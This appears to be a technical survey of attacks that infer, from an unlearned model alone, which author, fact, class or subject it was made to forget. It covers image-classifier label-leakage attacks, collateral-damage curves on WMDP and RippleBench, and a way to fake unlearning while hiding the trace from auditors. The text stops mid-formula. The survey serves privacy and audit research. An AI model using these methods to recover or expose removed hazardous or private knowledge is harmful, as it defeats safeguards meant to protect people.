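# Inferring What a Language Model Was Made to Forget from the Unlearned Model Alone

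## What it means to infer a removed topic from one model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it stops showing chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Developers may want this because a person invokes the right to be forgotten under European data-protection law, a publisher objects to a model that recites its books, or a safety team wants a model to know less about making pathogens. Deleting the source documents does not change a model that has already learned from them, and retraining a large language model for every request is far too expensive.

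The usual small-scale example is from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with a birthplace, parents, a genre and some books, and write 20 questions and answers about each one. Because these authors are fictional, a language model can learn about them only from this data. Training Llama-2-7B on the whole collection raised its ROUGE-L recall (roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the right order) from 0.36 to 0.98.

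Suppose the developer has to remove one of these authors, Jaime Vasquez. The 20 questions about Vasquez form the *forget set*, the examples to be unlearned. The other 3,980 form the *retain set*, on which the model's behaviour should not change. If unlearning succeeds, the model no longer gives Vasquez's birthplace but still gives those of the other authors.

In the *single-model setting*, a stranger receives that changed model but never sees the original. The problem is whether the stranger can work out that Vasquez is the author it was made to forget.

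Inferring a removed topic is different from two related problems, detection and recovery. Detection means determining whether a model has been unlearned at all. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to distinguish unlearned models from untouched ones by their outputs, and it was right more than 90% of the time even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed material. But a positive result doesn't identify the topic, so the stranger still has to consider all 200 authors and everything else the model might once have known. Recovery means getting the removed content back, which is often possible. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports models that seem to have forgotten until a little further training restores their old behaviour. But recovery attacks mostly start from a known target, as when someone trying to recover Vasquez's birthplace already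 knows to ask about Vasquez.

### Why the target alone can do harm

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of failure in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*. *Content leakage* means that the model still reveals the removed information. *Target leakage* means that an outsider can tell which information the developer removed, even if the model never reveals any of it.

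Whether target leakage is harmful by itself depends on how much a question reveals without its answer. Au and colleagues imagine a clinical assistant whose developer has suppressed the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses oddly when someone enters the patient's name together with that treatment, the refusal confirms the link. Their other case is a legal assistant trained not to discuss one company's pending purchase of another, where the pair of names is the secret. Leakage is harmless when a public chatbot has lost some knowledge of nerve agents, because few people would learn much from discovering the loss. The Vasquez case falls in between, because the name shows that the training data covered this person and that somebody wanted the material removed.

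Identifying the target can also cause indirect harm. Mou, Deepak and colleagues study single forgotten questions in *FUMA*, published in 2025 as *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. They point out that the target can expose a developer's internal policies, and that it shows an attacker where to start looking for the removed content. They also note that auditors could legitimately use the same techniques to check whether a company removed what it was required to remove.

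### What each method leaves in place of the answer

Most unlearning methods for language models fit one template, which Chen and colleagues write as

$$\theta_u = \arg\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer shows the removed knowledge, the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when its other knowledge is intact, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The families of methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which determines how the model responds when the stranger asks about Vasquez.

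**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by raising the standard training loss $L$ on the forget set instead of lowering it. This loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token (word or word-piece) of the correct answer. **Gradient difference** adds the retain term and minimises $-L(D_f) + L(D_r)$. Neither objective specifies what the model should produce in place of the old answer, so the model usually gives a different, wrong answer. The loss on the forget set can also grow without limit, and a long enough run damages the model's language as a whole. Maini and colleagues saw gibberish after as few as two passes over the data. One of their models, trained with a close relative of gradient difference, answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase that ended in the word "running" three times.

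**Preference methods** borrow from the training that makes chatbots favour some replies over others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. For unlearning, the preferred reply is a phrase such as "I don't know" and the rejected one is the old answer. With $\pi_0$ for the frozen original model, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right),$$

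where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the original. The product is a model that professes ignorance. Maini and colleagues found this objective unstable on TOFU and used a simpler relative, which trains the model directly on a hundred ways of saying that it does not know.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the preferred reply and keeps only the push away from the old answer. Au and colleagues show how this tames gradient ascent: each example's gradient carries the weight

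$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y_f|x_f)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y_f|x_f)^\beta+\pi_0(y_f|x_f)^\beta},$$

where $y_f$ is the old answer to the forget-set question $x_f$. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks towards 0 as the old answer becomes improbable, so the pushing stops by itself. The rest of the model still needs protection. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds a retain term to gradient ascent and NPO alike for that reason. Since NPO leaves the replacement open, it can yield a wrong answer or a refusal.

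**Activation perturbation** works on the model's internal vectors (activations) instead of its output. The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. At one chosen layer, RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction and holds those for retain-set text where they were. Later layers then receive noise whenever the removed subject comes up, so the model tends to produce garbled text.

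**Activation redirection** gives the same push a meaningful destination. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, collect prompts that the model already declines, either harmful requests or questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an imaginary country. They average the activations over these prompts, subtract the average over the forget set, and obtain a vector $r$ that points from "about Vasquez" to "cannot answer". In the notation of *TULIP* (2026), training then minimises

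$$\mathbb{E}_f\|a(x_f)-a_0(x_f)-c\,r\|_2+\mathbb{E}_r\|a(x_r)-a_0(x_r)\|_2,$$

with $a_0$ for the original activations, $a$ for the new ones and $c$ for the size of the shift. Only one weight matrix in the chosen layer has to change. The outcome is a fluent refusal that mentions the subject of the question.

Shen and colleagues asked models from most of these families for the effective date of a contract between two invented companies. The question comes from PISTOL, a benchmark about contracts between such companies, and the correct answer is 06-02-1998. The last column gives their measure of how closely the model's replies on the forget set resemble a set of stock refusals.

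| How the developer made the model | Reply | Similarity to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the contract | 05-09-2002 | 0.355 |
| Gradient ascent | 06-03-2007 | 0.353 |
| Gradient difference | 06-03-2007 | 0.355 |
| NPO | 05-09-2019 | 0.352 |
| DPO | "I'm not sure what you're asking." | 0.524 |
| LUNAR | cannot determine the date; names both companies | 0.677 |

In an example from Shen and colleagues, a retrained model that never saw the contract answered a question about it with a made-up date. They describe retrained models as openly stating that they cannot answer, but this one did not, probably because a model trained on hundreds of contract questions learns that every such question has a short factual answer. On this evidence, a model that never saw the contract would give a confident false date, so a polite refusal would stand out. This is only one question on one benchmark,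 and the pattern could reverse for a general-purpose chatbot that often admits it doesn't know.

### The ideal, and what it would hide

The retrained model in the first row is the standard that the field holds itself to. Ideally nobody could tell an unlearned model from one that never saw the forget set. The formal version takes its shape from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record in its input. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $R$ a model trained only on the retain set, both random because training is random. For every set $T$ of possible models,

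$$P(U\in T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(R\in T)+\delta,$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. Small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ cap the success of any test whatever. If a test raises a false alarm on 1% of retrained models, it can catch at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ percent of unlearned ones, plus $\delta$.

Checking this condition would take many full training runs, which is too expensive for a large language model. Maini and colleagues use a statistical comparison instead. For each forget-set question, they divide the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true answer, after adjusting for length. They compute this *truth ratio* for the unlearned model and for a model trained only on the retain set, then test whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. When the forget set covered two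 authors, none of the four methods they tested reached even 0.05, so the test distinguished the unlearned models from the retrained one. As Maini and colleagues point out, a model reduced to gibberish can pass because it assigns equally low probabilities to true and false answers. The test shows that the methods leave a difference, but because it needs the retrained model for comparison, it doesn't show whether anyone could detect that difference from the unlearned model alone.

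Perfect unlearning, meaning retraining on the other 199 authors, would not hide Vasquez from everybody either, because someone with a list of all 200 could question the model about each and notice who is missing. Retraining does remove any sign that the gap is deliberate, since a developer who had never come across Vasquez would have ended up with the same model. Single-model inference therefore relies on marks left by imperfect unlearning and on expectations about what a model of this kind ought to know. The marks can in principle distinguish a removal from an ordinary gap, which expectations cannot do because they only show that a gap is surprising.

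### The easier problem with two models

Research on leaks from unlearning began with an attacker who can compare the model before and after. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers, which assign each input a probability for every class. Their attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the model's owner deleted it. The attacker feeds the record to both versions, joins or subtracts the two lists of probabilities, and passes the result to a second classifier, trained to recognize deletions using pairs of models that the attacker built. On a decision tree that did not overfit its data, the usual attack, which uses only the original model, did little better than guessing. The two-model attack achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

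Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, dropped the requirement that the attacker already have the deleted record. The difference between the model's weights before and after unlearning approximates the gradient of the deleted example, and known techniques can turn a gradient back into an approximate image. With access to outputs only, their attacker sends the same probe inputs to both versions and infers the deleted example's label from the class in which the model has lost confidence.

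The approach carries over to language models, as Du, Wang and Ren (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, and others have shown. It even defeats *exact* unlearning, where the developer really does retrain without the forget set. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, a paper they later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, generate text from the combination

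$$\log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}}-\log p_{\text{after}}),\qquad w>1,$$

which exaggerates whatever the retraining took away. Given the first half of each removed passage, the small model Phi-1.5 reproduced the second half exactly for 22% of passages on a benchmark called MUSE. The original model by itself managed 10%.

All this depends on comparing the two versions of the model, because whatever the model does not know for ordinary reasons is the same in both and cancels out. Someone who has only the unlearned model cannot make that comparison. Vasquez's missing birthplace is mixed in with countless other facts that the model never learned. An exactly retrained model, which Wu and colleagues could exploit by comparison, shows no sign of removal when examined alone.

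### Access, and the size of the target

An outsider's measurements depend on their access to the model. With *black-box* access they see only outputs, but papers differ on which outputs count. Au and colleagues use only the generated text, which is all that customers of most commercial chatbots see. Mou and colleagues also include token probabilities, which allow measurements of loss and uncertainty that text alone does not. With *white-box* access the outsider has the weights, and so can compute gradients and inspect activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

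Outside knowledge matters as much, and "from the unlearned model alone" is seldom literally true. Many methods choose from a *candidate set*, a list of possible targets. Mou and colleagues give the attacker a list of questions, exactly one of which was forgotten. Au and colleagues' search method, Targeted Active Search, builds its list from prompts that the attacker knows are in the retain set. Both assumptions make the attacker's task considerably easier.

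Targets come in three sizes. The largest is a *domain*, such as virology. Developers test removal at this level with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Li and colleagues published together with the unlearning method RMU.

The next level down is the *entity*, one person or organisation about whom the model should forget everything. TOFU works at this level, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed of the field. TOFU's invented authors allow tight control, but the model learns them in a brief extra round of training just before the developer removes them. A real person's data doesn't normally get into a model this way. *RWKU* (2024) uses 200 famous people from Wikipedia whom models know from their original training, with 13,131 questions to test the forgetting and 11,379 on neighbouring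 knowledge. DUSK covers the case where the forget and retain sets share some facts, and the model should lose only what is unique to the forget set.

The smallest target is a *single question*, as when a model is made to forget Vasquez's birthplace but not Vasquez's books. PISTOL comes close to this level, since the removed item can be the link between two companies that both remain in the retain set under other contracts. Smaller targets are harder to guess. A blind guess has a 1 in 200 chance of naming the missing TOFU author and a 1 in 4,000 chance of naming the missing question.

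## Finding the deleted class of an image classifier

Image classifiers are the easiest case because the stranger already has a short list of possible targets. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs, sorts each picture into one of ten classes, such as cat, ship or automobile. In class-level unlearning, the developer removes one or more whole classes. If the developer removes the automobile class, the forget set is every picture of an automobile, the candidate set is the ten labels, and a random guess is right one time in ten.

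Someone with a few pictures of every class can easily find the deleted one by showing them to the model and noting which label it never outputs. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, so they study attackers who have less to work with. One has the weights and a little training data, another has only the weights, and a third can only send inputs and read the ten output probabilities. None of them has access to the original model, so they can't use Hu and colleagues' method of comparing the model before and after unlearning.

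Zheng and colleagues attack models produced by five unlearning methods. *Retraining* trains a new model without the deleted class, and *fine-tuning* continues training on the other classes until the model loses the deleted one. *Random labelling* trains the model on the forget set with wrong labels. *Amnesiac unlearning* subtracts the weight updates that the deleted pictures caused, which the developer must have recorded during training. *Negative gradient* is another name for gradient ascent.

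All five leave the output for the deleted label in place. Even the retrained classifier has ten outputs, although it was trained on images from only nine classes. If a developer rebuilt the model with nine outputs, the attacks below would have no leftover output to find.

### Reading the last layer

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $k$ a score

$$z_k(x)=w_k^{\top}\phi(x)+b_k,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers extract from picture $x$, $w_k$ holds the weights for the class, and the bias $b_k$ is a constant that does not depend on the picture. A softmax then turns the ten scores into probabilities $p_k$ that sum to 1.

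The biases alone can reveal an absent class, as largely the same group explains: Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, start from the gradient of the usual training loss,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y],$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Training moves each bias against its gradient, so every picture raises the bias of its own class and lowers the other nine. A class without pictures is never the correct one, and its bias only goes down. When the researchers removed three classes from CIFAR-10, both retraining and fine-tuning left those three biases well below the rest. Anyone with the weights could sort ten numbers and look at the bottom of the list.

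The same paper shows that a developer could fake unlearning by lowering a single bias. Subtracting 15 from one class's bias cut accuracy on that class from 93.2% to zero in about 0.02 seconds, and accuracy on the other classes rose slightly. The earlier layers still held everything they had learned about the class. To hide the low bias, a developer can add a penalty to the training loss that raises a forgotten class's bias whenever it falls below a chosen floor. With this penalty, the model still never recognised the deleted CIFAR-10 class and scored 95.9% on the others. The penalty probably gives little protection against attacks that don't read the biases, because the model still cannot predict the deleted class.

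The *Label Leakage* attacks on parameters use the whole last layer. The attacker copies the earlier layers of the target model, freezes them, and trains new last layers on small batches of pictures. Some batches come from retained classes and others from a class that may be missing. Write $w$ for the target's last-layer parameters and $w'$ for those of one such auxiliary model. The derivation assumes a squared loss and features rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance, in which case the best parameters are simply

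$$w=\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,],$$

the average of the features weighted by the label. An auxiliary model trained on retained data arrives at nearly the same average as the target, so the dot product $\langle w,w'\rangle$ is clearly positive. One trained on the missing class arrives at a different average, and if the two averages are orthogonal the product is zero. By the same reasoning, the difference $w-w'$ is small for retained data and larger for the missing class.

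Zheng and colleagues use three methods to decide from these numbers what was forgotten. K-means clustering splits the dot products into a high group and a low group. Youden's index picks the cut-off with the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. A decision tree classifies the difference vectors. The index and the tree both need examples already labelled "retained" or "forgotten". Those labels are what the attacker is trying to find out, though an attacker could perhaps fit both methods on a practice model. All three methods also need pictures from the deleted class, and an attacker who has those could usually run a simpler test by showing them to the model. These attacks are better evidence that the last layer contains information about the deleted class than that an outsider would need them to find it.

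### Synthesising an input for each class

An attacker can use model inversion without any pictures. For each class on the list, the attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it until the model assigns that class the highest possible probability.

An attacker who has the weights follows the gradient of the loss for the chosen class, with two extra terms that keep the pixel values small and the image smooth. The outcome depends on the starting noise, so the attacker tries several starts and keeps the best. For an attacker who lacks the weights, Zheng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which starts with random images and scores each by the model's probability for the chosen class. It then splices pairs of high scorers at a random point and perturbs a random pixel. The best images pass unchanged into the next generation.

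The synthetic inputs look like noise, even for classes the model handles well. Earlier researchers had judged inversion by eye. According to the survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), Chundawat and colleagues recovered class features from a fully trained model but only random patterns from retrained and unlearned ones, and took this as a sign of robustness. Zheng and colleagues look at the output probabilities instead. The model is highly confident about the synthetic input for a retained class but much less confident about the one for the deleted class, so the failed inversion reveals which class was deleted.

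They use two rules to decide how low is low enough. For the *threshold criterion*, let $m_i$ be the highest probability in the model's output for the synthetic input of class $i$, out of $T$ classes. The attacker computes

$$\mu=\frac1T\sum_i m_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_i (m_i-\mu)^2},\qquad \theta=\mu-\alpha\sigma,$$

and flags every class with $m_i<\theta$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how far below the average a class must fall.

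The *entropy criterion* uses the whole output vector $p$. Its entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}p_j\log p_j,$$

is near zero when one class takes almost all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The attacker sorts the entries of each vector by size, splits the vectors into two clusters with k-means, and treats the cluster with the higher average entropy as the forgotten one.

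The following numbers are invented. They describe a classifier with five classes from which the developer has deleted automobiles.

| Synthetic input for | Aeroplane | Automobile | Cat | Ship | Truck | Highest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Automobile | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.42 |
| Cat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
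| Ship | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Truck | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The highest probabilities average 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.224. With $\alpha=1$, the threshold is 0.624, and only automobile falls below it. The entropies also clearly separate automobile from the other classes, since the largest possible entropy for five classes is $\log 5\approx1.61$.

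The two criteria can give different answers for which class was deleted. The threshold criterion gives the class the attacker was targeting, while the entropy criterion gives the class with the largest probability in the flagged vector. If the 0.40 and the 0.30 in the second row were swapped, the threshold criterion would still give automobile, but the entropy criterion would give truck.

### How often the attacks succeed

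Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 and three other ten-class datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four datasets. The first five columns of figures are for one deleted class. The last is for three deleted classes, averaged over all five unlearning methods.

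| Attack | Attacker has | Negative gradient | Fine-tuning | Random labels | Amnesiac | Retraining | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, Youden's index | weights, some data | 82 | 85 | 89 | 85 | 91 | 88 |
| Dot product, k-means | weights, some data | 80 | 84 | 88 | 84 | 90 | 87 |
| Difference, decision tree | weights, some data | 90 | 90 | 93 | 91 | 94 | 96 |
| Gradient inversion, threshold | weights | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
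| Gradient inversion, entropy | weights | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Genetic inversion, threshold | probabilities | 78 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 79 | 76 |
| Genetic inversion, entropy | probabilities | 78 | 79 | 74 | 75 | 71 | 74 |

Some of these figures overstate how well the attacks work. Success is the share of classes that the attacker correctly labels as forgotten or retained, and Zheng and colleagues compare it with a guessing rate of 50%. But when one class in ten is missing, an attacker who always answers "nothing was forgotten" scores 90%, which is better than the black-box attacks' 71% to 79%. With three classes missing, the same answer scores 70%, and the black-box attacks beat it by only a few points. The 50% baseline may be right for the auxiliary-model attacks, because their trials seem to be individual auxiliary models, and one SVHN comparison used 200 of each kind.

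White-box inversion still performs well against the stricter baseline. A score of 100% means the attack made no mistake about any class on any of the four datasets. It did worst against negative gradient, possibly because that method often left the class partly intact. The unlearned models still recognised 17% of the deleted pictures on CIFAR-10 and 29% on SVHN. The MNIST results for retraining also call for some caution. The retrained model there recognised 28% of the digit images supposedly left out of its training, whereas retrained classifiers in the group's paper on biases scored zero in all six settings.

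The parameter attacks came close to 100% in most tests on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but did clearly worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions of the derivation, which fit some data and models better than others. They also used ResNet-18 for SVHN and CIFAR-10 and the much smaller LeNet for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the difference could come from the data, the network or both. White-box inversion exceeded 80% on all four datasets, and black-box inversion did best on SVHN.

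Inversion also breaks down when too much is missing. On SVHN models retrained without several classes, the white-box attack fell sharply once more than four of the ten were gone, and the black-box attack once more than seven were. The parameter attacks stayed accurate throughout. The threshold formula implies a limit of this kind. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the classes is missing, all retained classes reach one level of confidence, and all missing ones reach a single lower level. The rule then flags the missing classes only if

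$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}>\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this holds when four of the ten classes are missing but fails when five are, which is where the white-box attack collapsed. A smaller $\alpha$ would raise the limit but cause more false alarms when few classes are missing.

### A class removed or a class never seen

A model that lacks a class may have unlearned it or may never have learned it. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) tests which is true, using real pictures of a class already known to be missing. A ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles mostly labels them as trucks, the most similar remaining class. The researchers fit a small classifier to separate trucks from the other retained classes by the model's truck score, then measured the share of automobile pictures it classified as trucks. The share was 90% for retrained models,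 77% after fine-tuning, 17% after gradient ascent, and 7% after SalUn, which mainly edits the weights most relevant to the forget set.

Most unlearning methods leave a pattern of errors that a simple lack of training would not produce. *NOVO* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for image models, raises the same worry, using the example of a cat that the model consistently labels as a train. Its method tends to relabel images from the deleted class as a similar class, but it confused people with non-insect invertebrates because no similar class remained. The test by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues is informative, but it needs pictures of the missing class and at least one retrained model for comparison.

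An attacker might need only unlabelled pictures to identify the deleted class. Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*, train a second model on the labels the unlearned model predicts, errors included, and keep the labels on which both models confidently agree. On CIFAR-10, unlearning with SalUn had cut accuracy on the forgotten pictures to 12%. The procedure raised it to 62% when the attacker could only query the model, and to almost 100% when the attacker could also retrain it. They aimed to recover labels, not to identify a deleted class, and the forget set held only half the pictures from each of five classes. Still, an attacker could compare the recovered labels with the unlearned model's answers and see which classes account for the disagreements.

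### Why confidence is informative here

An attacker can identify the deleted class by its low confidence only because the retained classes score higher. Training pushes the probability of each retained class towards 1 on its own pictures, so the synthetic inputs for these classes all reach about the same confidence, and a class that falls short is easy to spot. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) found a similar difference with real pictures in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. Pictures from a forgotten class got substantially lower confidence than retained pictures that the model classified correctly. The attacker can also test every candidate class, because each has its own output. Low confidence is unlikely to mean that the model never learned the class, since a developer would probably not create an output for a class without having pictures of it.

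A language model meets none of these conditions. Its outputs are tokens, and the tokens that spell Jaime Vasquez's birthplace also appear in many other sentences, so no bias or weight vector corresponds to Vasquez alone. Nobody has a complete list of the subjects a general-purpose model once covered.

Confidence also varies across the subjects a language model was not made to forget. An untouched model may put almost all its probability on one answer for the capital of France but spread it widely for the parents of a minor novelist. If an answer can be worded in several ways, the probability is spread across them even when the model has learned the fact. Entropy is therefore a poor guide to which question a language model was made to forget. Inversion is also harder to apply to a language model, because the attacker must choose a target output. For a classifier, the target is one of ten known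 labels, but for a forgotten fact about Vasquez, it would be the answer itself.

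## Damage to neighbouring knowledge, and searching for it

Unlearning usually affects more than the forget set. Removing Vasquez, for example, may also damage what the model knows about the other 199 authors, or about anything else that resembles the deleted material. Researchers call this unintended loss *collateral damage*. If it is worst close to the target, someone with only the unlearned model could in principle use it to work out what was removed.

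### Why forgetting spreads

A model uses the same weights to answer questions on many subjects, and texts on related subjects produce similar activations. A training step that changes how the model handles one virus therefore also changes how it handles others. RMU relies on the retain set, not the forget loss, to mark where the hazardous subject ends, so knowledge of ordinary virology is unprotected if the retain set contains nothing about it.

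Forgetting can also spread through shared words. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made models forget the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. When the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set, the RMU model broke down at every capitalised "Challenger" but not at the lower-case word. Asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, it repeated "Answer" over and over.

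Facts that share an entity are connected too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Anyone can infer the forgotten fact from the other two. To prevent this, a developer has to weaken the neighbouring facts as well, so some of the damage around a target may be deliberate. The contracts in PISTOL are also linked, through shared companies.

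### Damage by subject

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the earliest detailed figures for a whole domain. Its first version used CUT, a forerunner of RMU. CUT compares the model's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with those for "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushes the activations for forget-set text along the difference. The researchers removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

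Three older methods serve as baselines for CUT. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers, SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget set, and SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Virology | College biology | Computer security | College computer science | All of MMLU |
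|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 52.4 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 58.5 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 40.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| SCRUB | 43.4 | 41.0 | 53.5 | 62.0 | 49.0 | 51.9 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 40.4 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| CUT | 29.3 | 22.9 | 64.6 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 56.6 | 88.2 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 72.9 |
| CUT | 30.9 | 27.7 | 81.9 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 |

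After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr lost 29.5 points on virology but less than one on college biology, a difference that clearly indicates the target. The damage from SSD was too broad to identify the target, since virology fell by 12 points while the overall MMLU score fell by 17.

These comparisons use scores from before unlearning, which someone with only the unlearned model doesn't have. Even so, the CUT version of Zephyr would look odd to them, since a model that gets 65% on college biology should not do worse than guessing on virology. The removal of cybersecurity knowledge would be much harder to notice, because the model still scored 50% on computer security, higher than its score on college computer science. Judging by low scores alone, they would be more likely to suspect that mathematics had been removed, but Zephyr got only 34.6% there even before unlearning.

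How far the damage spreads also depends on the subject removed. When Li and colleagues used CUT to remove law from Zephyr, accuracy in jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. When they removed physics, accuracy in mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%.

### How damage falls off with distance

Exam subjects are a coarse measure of closeness. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built a finer one in *RippleBench*. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, retrieved the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write five multiple-choice questions per article. This gave them 352,961 distinct questions at known distances from a removed topic. For influenza B, the nearest articles concern other influenza viruses, those ranked 50 to 100 include articles on rhinoviruses, and those beyond 500, such as lists of films, have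 no real connection to it.

They define the *ripple effect* at distance $x$ from a removed topic $c$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\big],$$

where $U$ is accuracy on questions about a topic $c'$, $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, and for all eight the loss was largest near the target and shrank with distance. ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing of the domain, showed a smooth recovery. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later retraining, caused steep losses that persisted at every distance.

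The formula requires the original model, but the unlearned model alone may be enough. The original's accuracy was high and roughly constant at all distances. If it is a constant $B$, the unlearned model's accuracy at distance $x$ is $B-\mathcal{R}(x)$, and the dip in accuracy is visible without knowing $B$. Someone with only the unlearned model could plot this curve around many candidate topics and choose the one with the deepest dip.

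Rinberg and colleagues did not try this, and it may be difficult. Their flat line is an average over hundreds of topics, and the questions around any single topic may be easier or harder than those further away. They also saw small bumps at the same distances for every method, which they attribute to the questions. Someone without the original model could not subtract these bumps by comparison, and could mistake them for damage. Methods that cause losses everywhere also leave a shallower dip.

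The damage is also concentrated on the WMDP questions. Performance fell much less on questions about the closest topics, a difference that Rinberg and colleagues call the "bomb-next-door" gap. They suspect that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. If so, someone who doesn't know the target and whose questions merely come close to it would see only a fraction of the loss.

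The shape of the curve seems to depend more on the unlearning method than on the model. ELM produced nearly identical curves on four model families. The paper makes the same claim for RMU, although it lists RMU runs on only two families. An outsider might therefore be able to infer the unlearning method from the curve's shape and the removed knowledge from the position of the dip.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) kept the unlearning method fixed and varied the text to be forgotten. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and unlearned each set separately. Their main measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when the model predicts a text less well. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages.

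| Passages tested | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Others in the same cluster | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| The other nine clusters | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Perplexity distinguishes text near the removed material from text far from it quite well, but accuracy hardly does. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on passages from the removed cluster and by about 3 points on everything else. Someone who sees only the text of the model's answers would need to ask a great many questions to detect such a small difference.

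Su and colleagues then predicted the damage before any unlearning took place. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, their target is the ratio

$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})},$$

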